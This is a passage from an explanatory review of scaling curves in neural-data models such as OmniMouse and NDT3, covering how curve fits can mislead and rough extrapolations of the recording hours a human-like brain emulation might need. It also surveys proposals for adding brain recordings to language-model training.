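The largest gains came from training the readouts on more pairs of images and recorded responses. Scores rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of pairs. The fitted ceilings were about 0.8 for the largest fMRI dataset and just above 0.9 for a large monkey dataset. For the other four datasets they were exactly 1.0, even though the best scores so far were between 0.26 and 0.49.

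A ceiling of exactly 1.0 is hard to take literally. It is the highest score the measure allows, so the scores may not have levelled off enough to estimate a lower ceiling. A fitted ceiling also applies only to the kind of readout used in the fit. When Gokce and colleagues replaced the linear readouts on the monkey data with an attention-based readout shared across animals, the score rose from 0.801 to 0.846 without any new recordings.

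### How fits mislead

Suppose a team trains a decoder on five amounts of data, from 100 to 1,600 hours. The numbers here are invented. One researcher fits a logarithmic curve, which adds 0.02 to the score with every doubling. Another fits a power law with a ceiling of 0.729:

logarithmic: S = 0.50 + 0.02 × log₂(h/100)

power law: S = 0.729 − 0.232 × (h/100)^−0.15

| Hours of data (h) | Logarithmic curve | Power law with a ceiling |
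|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.497 |
| 200 | 0.520 | 0.520 |
| 400 | 0.540 | 0.541 |
| 800 | 0.560 | 0.559 |
| 1,600 | 0.580 | 0.576 |
| 6,400 (not measured) | 0.620 | 0.605 |
| 102,400 (not measured) | 0.700 | 0.647 |

Over the measured range, the curves differ by at most 0.004, which is less than many of these experiments can detect. But the logarithmic curve reaches a score of 0.70 at about 100,000 hours of data, while the power law reaches it at about 105 million, a thousand times as many. The logarithmic curve reaches 0.75 at about 580,000 hours, and the power law never reaches it.

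Having few data points makes this worse. A power law with a ceiling has three constants to fit, while MtM's curve has three points and iBrain's has four. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) notes that when several sets of constants fit equally well, the optimizer determines which set the researcher gets.

The floor is often the hardest constant to estimate, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that an error in it distorts the exponent. If the assumed floor is too low, loss that no amount of data could remove is counted as loss that shrinks very slowly with more data, so the fitted exponent is too small. The EEG fits show signs of this, since the fitted floor was zero in 11 of the 20 combinations of network and dataset, which would mean perfect and fully confident classification with enough data. Across all 20, the exponents for the number of people ranged from 0.07 to 1.99.

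Overfitting can exaggerate the value of more data, because a large model trained on little data may score very low. When Zhang and colleagues trained NEDS on 74 sessions to predict neural activity from behavior, it scored 0.18 bits per spike higher than the larger single-session model, but only 0.07 higher than the smaller one. Similarly, on worm recordings from the Flavell laboratory, pooling sessions nearly tripled POCO's score to 0.213, but a simple network that used only each neuron's own past activity scored 0.236 on single sessions.

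A model that is too small or poorly suited to the data causes the opposite error, because its curve flattens too early. In *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation*, a study of gene activity, Sharipov, Mukhtarov and Molybog (2026) argue that plateaus in earlier studies could reflect limited model capacity. They found clear gains from both data and parameters when they varied the two independently. The network's design can also flatten the curve. On the International Brain Laboratory's recordings, Zhang and colleagues found that NDT2 gained little or nothing between 10 and 34 sessions, while the stitched version of NDT1 kept improving. They suspect that NDT2's fixed patches worked poorly with sessions of 200 to 1,000 neurons.

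The most useful check is to predict the result of a larger experiment before looking at it. Mauricio and colleagues fitted their formula using at most half the people in each dataset, then predicted the loss with 75 and 100 percent of them. The typical error was below 0.1 in 17 of the 20 cases. This is encouraging, but it tests the formula over only one doubling of the number of people. In the invented example, the two curves would still be within 0.01 of each other at 3,200 hours.

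## What the curves imply for human-like models

A scaling curve can only forecast the metric it plots. The curves for motor cortex, visual cortex and brain-wide recordings measure how well a model predicts neural activity in a few brain regions, or behavior in a few tasks. Advocates of low-fidelity emulation want a model that acts like a person in all kinds of situations, and none of these curves measures that.

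### Predicting, decoding and acting

OmniMouse forecasts one second of activity in a mouse's visual cortex. NDT3 and POYO decode behavior, mostly practiced movements. Decoding requires recordings from a living brain, which an emulation would not have. OmniMouse's best correlation for running speed, 0.75, reflects how much information about running the mouse's visual cortex contains. The model infers the speed from the mouse's neurons and does not produce the decision to run. An emulation would have to generate the neural activity itself, turn it into actions and respond to the results.

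Mineault and colleagues call a model of this kind an embodied digital twin. They start from a definition by Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, who wrote an early roadmap for whole brain emulation. The model should predict every later state of a brain and body from their state at one moment, within a set margin of error. The state can include firing rates, limb positions and the wiring that stores memories.

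Mineault and colleagues consider a model that forecasts neural activity "not sufficient" for a digital twin because it leaves out the loop between the animal and its surroundings. When a mouse turns its head, its view changes, which affects its next neural response. A twin therefore also needs a simulated body, senses and environment.

Requiring a model to predict every later state is probably too strict a test, because brains seem to operate near the edge of chaos, where small errors grow quickly. If an error starts at 1 percent and doubles every second, it reaches 100 percent in less than seven seconds, and a model that starts out ten times as accurate lasts only 3.3 seconds longer. Mineault and colleagues compare this to the weather, which forecasters can predict for a few days, and the climate, which they can describe decades ahead. Over long periods, a digital twin would only have to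 behave in ways typical of the animal. One proposed test is the "embodied Turing test", in which a judge tries to tell a virtual animal from a real one, including in environments outside the training data. Other tests would measure whether the virtual animal learns, and fails to learn, the same things as a real one.

A few projects go beyond a single brain region. *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* introduces a whole-brain model of the larval zebrafish, an animal in which microscopes can record a large share of the neurons. The model forecasts each neuron's spiking from past activity and from what the fish senses, and it links brain state to behavior. Mineault and colleagues describe an approach that starts from behavior, in which a network learned to move a simulated rat body by imitating real rats. The network's internal activity resembled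 activity in the brain circuits that real rats use to control movement.

### An extrapolation from OmniMouse

The calculation below is a rough illustration based on the scores Willeke and colleagues published for OmniMouse. It is not one of their results, and they do not extrapolate the model's curves.

When forecasting with video, the 5-million-parameter model had a single-trial correlation of 0.25 after training on 8 sessions and 0.32 after training on 323. That is a gain of 0.07 over 5.3 doublings of the data, or about 0.013 per doubling. If each further doubling adds the same amount, reaching 0.50 would take about 14 more, which is some 13,000 times the data, or more than 4 million sessions. A hundred laboratories each recording one session a day would need about 120 years to collect that much.

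The answer is very sensitive to small errors. Both scores are rounded to two decimal places, so the true gain could be anywhere between 0.06 and 0.08. From rounding alone, the answer could be anywhere from about 3,300 to 90,000 times the data, and differences between training runs would widen the range.

A straight line is also optimistic, because correlations can't rise forever. An alternative is to assume that the gap between the score and the noise ceiling shrinks as a power law that passes through the same two scores. Willeke and colleagues did not correct their scores for the ceiling, so the table shows results for several possible ceilings.

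| Assumed curve | Data needed to reach 0.50 |
|---|---|
| Straight logarithmic line | 13,000 times |
| Power law, ceiling of 1.00 | 110,000 times |
| Power law, ceiling of 0.80 | 350,000 times |
| Power law, ceiling of 0.60 | 26 million times |
| Power law, ceiling of 0.55 | 1.7 billion times |
| Power law, ceiling of 0.50 or lower | Never reaches it |

A low ceiling is quite possible for single trials. The example that introduced the noise ceiling had one of 0.45.

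The estimate is lower for a larger model. The 80-million-parameter version scored 0.34 with 323 sessions. If it improves from there at the smaller model's rate, it needs about 4,700 times as much data to reach 0.50. If it started at 0.25 with 8 sessions, like the smaller model, then it improves faster and needs only about 700 times as much. But if it overfit those 8 sessions, this calculation overstates its rate of improvement.

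A better design can matter even more. Moving from the earlier model by Schmidt and colleagues to OmniMouse's design raised the score as much as the 40-fold increase in data did. One more improvement of that size would cut the straight-line estimate from 13,000 times the data to about 330 times. Three would take the score past 0.50 with no new recordings, although we can't tell from the curve whether such improvements exist.

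None of these figures is an estimate for human-like behavior. The target of 0.50 is arbitrary, and nobody knows what score in visual cortex, if any, would correspond to a model that behaves like a mouse. The slope comes from calcium imaging of head-fixed mice that could run on a wheel while watching videos. Recordings from people would involve different instruments, brain regions and activities, and would have their own slope.

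### Published estimates

There are few estimates of how much recording a human-like model would need, and none of those below is based on a measured scaling curve.

Mineault and colleagues counted about 100,000 hours of neural recordings in public archives as of 2024, including roughly 3.3 million neuron-hours of single-neuron data from animals. Most of the single-neuron data came from a few datasets, mainly of zebrafish and mice. OmniMouse alone now has about as many neuron-hours, or twice as many, by the rough calculation in the section on tokens. These figures don't measure how much data a twin would need.

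The number of independent patterns in neural activity affects how large a model has to be and how many neurons researchers have to sample. In recordings from worms, zebrafish and mice, this number grew as a power of the number of recorded neurons, with exponents between 0.5 and 0.91. Extrapolating to a whole mouse brain gave estimates from about 10,000 to about a million patterns, a range so wide that a firm estimate for humans is still a long way off. The estimates also depend on how varied the stimuli and behavior are and on how long the recording lasts.

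Patrick Mineault gave a more direct figure at the 2024 workshop on brain emulation for safe AI. According to Rao, he said there may be close to the right amount of data to train brain models, "with about a million hours of neural data corresponding to a trillion tokens". The summary doesn't make clear whether the million hours already existed or were the amount required, and the count of public data from the same year was only a tenth as large. The figure works out to about 280 tokens per second, which is a recording with roughly 180 channels in NDT3's format but fewer than six neurons in the Neural Pile's. A trillion tokens is close to the size of Chinchilla's training text, but the comparison is useful only if a model learns about as much from a neural token as from a word fragment, and OmniMouse's early plateau suggests that it learns much less.

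The workshop's cost estimates don't include a number of recording hours. Its summary table gives seven years for a low-fidelity human emulation, while the working group on low-fidelity emulation gives 20 years for comprehensive human modeling. One of the group's measures of success was a roadmap linking the scale of recordings to model quality, so it still hoped to find that relationship. Netholabs, a British neuroscience startup, similarly describes scaling laws for human brain emulation as its ultimate goal.

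The most explicit calculation comes from *A Cosmic Echo*, an undated blog post about training a model to generate scalp EEG. The author starts from Llama-70b, a language model trained on 2 trillion tokens. A somewhat larger network might need 1.5 trillion, and 15 passes over the same data would reduce the unique tokens needed to 120 billion. Assuming a person produces three "tokens" of thought per second, the author arrives at 84 million hours of EEG. Collecting it might take 10,000 people, 500 days and a billion dollars.

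However, 120 billion tokens at three per second is only 11 million hours. Repeated passes also help less than the author assumes. Under the formula that Han and colleagues fitted to intracranial EEG, 15 passes are equivalent to about 8.3 times as much unique data, which would raise the requirement to about 17 million hours.

These corrections matter less than the assumption that a third of a second of EEG is as useful for training as a word fragment. The author thinks it might be more useful, because 64 channels of EEG may hold more information than one word fragment, but much of that information could be noise or irrelevant to thought. On Neuroprobe, even DIVER-1, which was trained on cleaner signals recorded inside the skull, barely beat a small network that had no pretraining.

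### The analogy with sudden new abilities

Extrapolating a smooth curve could also miss a sudden change. Willeke and colleagues note that larger datasets seem to bring modest gains in brain models, as they do in language models, but that small improvements in language models have led to "phase transitions to qualitatively new abilities". They suggest that larger and richer neural datasets might lead to similar transitions in brain models.

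Part of this suddenness can come from the way a test is scored. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and a model passes only if it gets all of them right:

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |

The model improves gradually, but its pass rate rises sharply. This partly supports the analogy, because a simulated animal also has to get many moments in a row right, so a small gain at each moment could change its behavior a lot. But researchers can predict the jump only if they know the task and how accurate each step has to be. For brain models, nobody has defined such a task or found the accuracy it requires.

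The analogy also depends on what the data contains. Text includes many examples of arithmetic, translation and argument, so learning them helps a language model predict text. The mice in OmniMouse had no task to perform, so learning how a mouse explores a new place or deals with a rival would do little to help a model predict more hours of the same recordings.

So far, OmniMouse's predictions of neural activity show no early sign of such a change. Model size helped most with forecasting without video, but even there the score rose gradually. Language models gained their new abilities as developers increased both model size and data, whereas OmniMouse has already stopped benefiting from greater size. A new ability could still appear, but the analogy provides no way to estimate how much data it would take.

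### Adding brain data to existing AI models

A human-like model may not have to learn everything from brain recordings, because language models already imitate a good deal of human behavior. A scientist quoted in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* calls them brain simulators "in a sense", although they process information differently from brains. Brain data might then only have to correct such a model, which should take far less data than training one from scratch.

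Gwern's *WBE and DRL* proposes an early version of this idea, using recordings from many people to guide ordinary deep learning. Researchers would show the same images to a group of people, record their brain activity, and train one network to match each person's responses in turn, so that it learns what human brains have in common rather than copying any one of them. Gwern expected that training on much more ordinary data would usually work better on existing benchmarks, but thought using brain recordings was promising in the long run. *Research direction be the AGI you want to see in the world* suggests simply adding EEG, fMRI, eye tracking, speech and movement records to a language model's training data.

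Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, describes how brain data could enter the later stages of training, in which people rate a model's outputs. One proposal concerns step-by-step reasoning. Training would maximize the average value of

r − β log(π/π_ref) − γB

r is the predicted human rating of a possible next step. π is the probability the model gives to that step, and π_ref is the probability it gave before this stage of training, so the second term keeps the model from changing too much. B comes from the brain activity of a person considering the step, and is higher when that activity suggests the step is unreliable. β and γ weight the last two terms.

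Suppose two steps both have a rating of 1, but B is 0.2 for the first and 0.8 for the second. With γ = 0.5, and leaving out the middle term, their values are 0.9 and 0.6, so training would favor the first step despite the equal ratings. A second model could learn to predict B, so that people would not have to be scanned for every example.

Collecting brain data could be fairly cheap. Donoso suggests adding simple EEG recorders to rating sessions that companies already run, so the only extra cost would be the recording. But the paper is theoretical, and Donoso considers existing results "insufficient to establish the scaling laws of brain-generated data".

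Some experimental evidence supports the general approach. *Brain2Model Transfer* (2025) cites a 2018 study by Fong and colleagues that used features from brain recordings to guide an image classifier. More recently, according to Mineault and colleagues, researchers fine-tuned three families of speech models on fMRI recordings of people listening to stories. After fine-tuning, the models' internal activity more closely matched activity in the brain's language areas, and the models improved at tasks such as speech recognition.

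Other results are less encouraging. Mineault and colleagues also cite a study that found no benefit from fine-tuning language models on fMRI recordings of people making moral decisions. The dataset may have been too small. fMRI is also an indirect signal, as *Inducing human like biases in moral reasoning LMs* points out, because it tracks blood flow and not the computations themselves. In the vision experiments by Gokce and colleagues, fine-tuning on brain data made a network match the brain slightly better but classify images slightly worse.

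Mineault and colleagues recommend recording a few people for at least tens of hours each, and ideally hundreds, because it takes a long time to work out how noisy brain activity corresponds to a network's activity. This is thousands of times less than the million hours from the workshop, but it is for improving an existing model rather than building a person's behavior from scratch.

Human-like models could also be trained on behavior, which is much easier to collect than brain data. Mineault and colleagues cite estimates that speech conveys about 39 bits per second and that many other kinds of behavior convey at most 10. The highest rates they found for decoding brain activity were 13.3 bits per second for speech from electrodes, 7.0 for text from fMRI, and 1.3 for free spelling with EEG. (EEG systems in which people look at flickering targets reach 16.9, but they mostly measure where someone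 is looking.) At the fMRI rate, 100 hours of scanning would yield about 2.5 million bits, compared with 14 million from 100 hours of recorded speech.

These rates measure how much of an intended message a decoder can recover, not whatever else the signal contains. Advocates are interested in the rest, such as doubts, motives and intuitions that people can't or won't put into words. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 forum post about emulation more broadly, expresses doubt that emulation would reveal much about human values that people and language models couldn't reveal more cheaply.

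Researchers could settle at least part of this disagreement by fine-tuning one copy of a language model on people's behavior and another on the same behavior plus brain recordings, then comparing the two on unfamiliar situations. Repeating this with different numbers of hours of data would produce two scaling curves, and the gap between them would show what the brain data adds. The curves for OmniMouse or NDT3 can't replace this experiment, because those models don't start with what a language model has learned from text.

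### From brain regions to a whole person

Building a human-like model mainly from brain recordings requires combining many partial recordings. *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads*, a 2023 sketch of such a model, argues that training one huge network on every available recording would probably fail. Each kind of data usually comes from a different subject, and some brain regions have hardly any detailed data from anyone. The network would be "impossibly data-hungry" and would produce nonsense for regions missing from its training data.

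Connections between regions make the problem harder. A brain with 200 regions has 19,900 pairs of regions. A session that records five regions at once covers ten pairs, so covering every pair once would take at least 1,990 sessions. Excellent models of each separate region would not solve this, because they would contain no information about how the regions interact.

In the sketch, each brain region has its own module, and the modules are trained together so that their combined activity also matches whole-brain measurements such as EEG or fMRI, or the person's choices. If the general model is good enough, a limited scan might then be enough to adapt the result to one individual. The evidence for this last step is mixed. In mouse visual cortex, a pretrained core at least halved the recording time needed for a new animal, but in motor cortex, data from other subjects often helped very little.

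More recordings of the same kind also can't settle some questions about cause and effect. Suppose two neurons always fire together. The first could be driving the second, the second could be driving the first, or a third could be driving both. Models of all three cases would predict ordinary activity equally well, but their predictions would differ if the first neuron fell silent. That difference may matter when an emulation is in an unfamiliar situation. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, a summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, notes that passive recordings rarely determine a model's parameters, so researchers also need experiments that disturb the brain and measure its response.

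Language models are the best counterexample to these doubts. They also learned from passive data and gained broad abilities by predicting one token at a time, so the training method is not necessarily the obstacle. But their data came from people writing about almost everything, whereas most single-neuron recordings come from animals doing one task or none. The low-fidelity approach therefore depends heavily on recording a wide enough range of behavior, and the workshop participants listed the difficulty of doing so among its main risks.

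Researchers could use small animals to test whether better prediction leads to more lifelike behavior. In worms and larval zebrafish, they can record a large share of the neurons and simulate the body. They could train a series of models on increasing amounts of data, have each one control a virtual animal, and check whether the models that predict neural activity best also behave most like the real animal. The workshop's low-fidelity group estimated that a proof of principle in a non-mammal would take two to four years and cost $2.5 million to $10 million.
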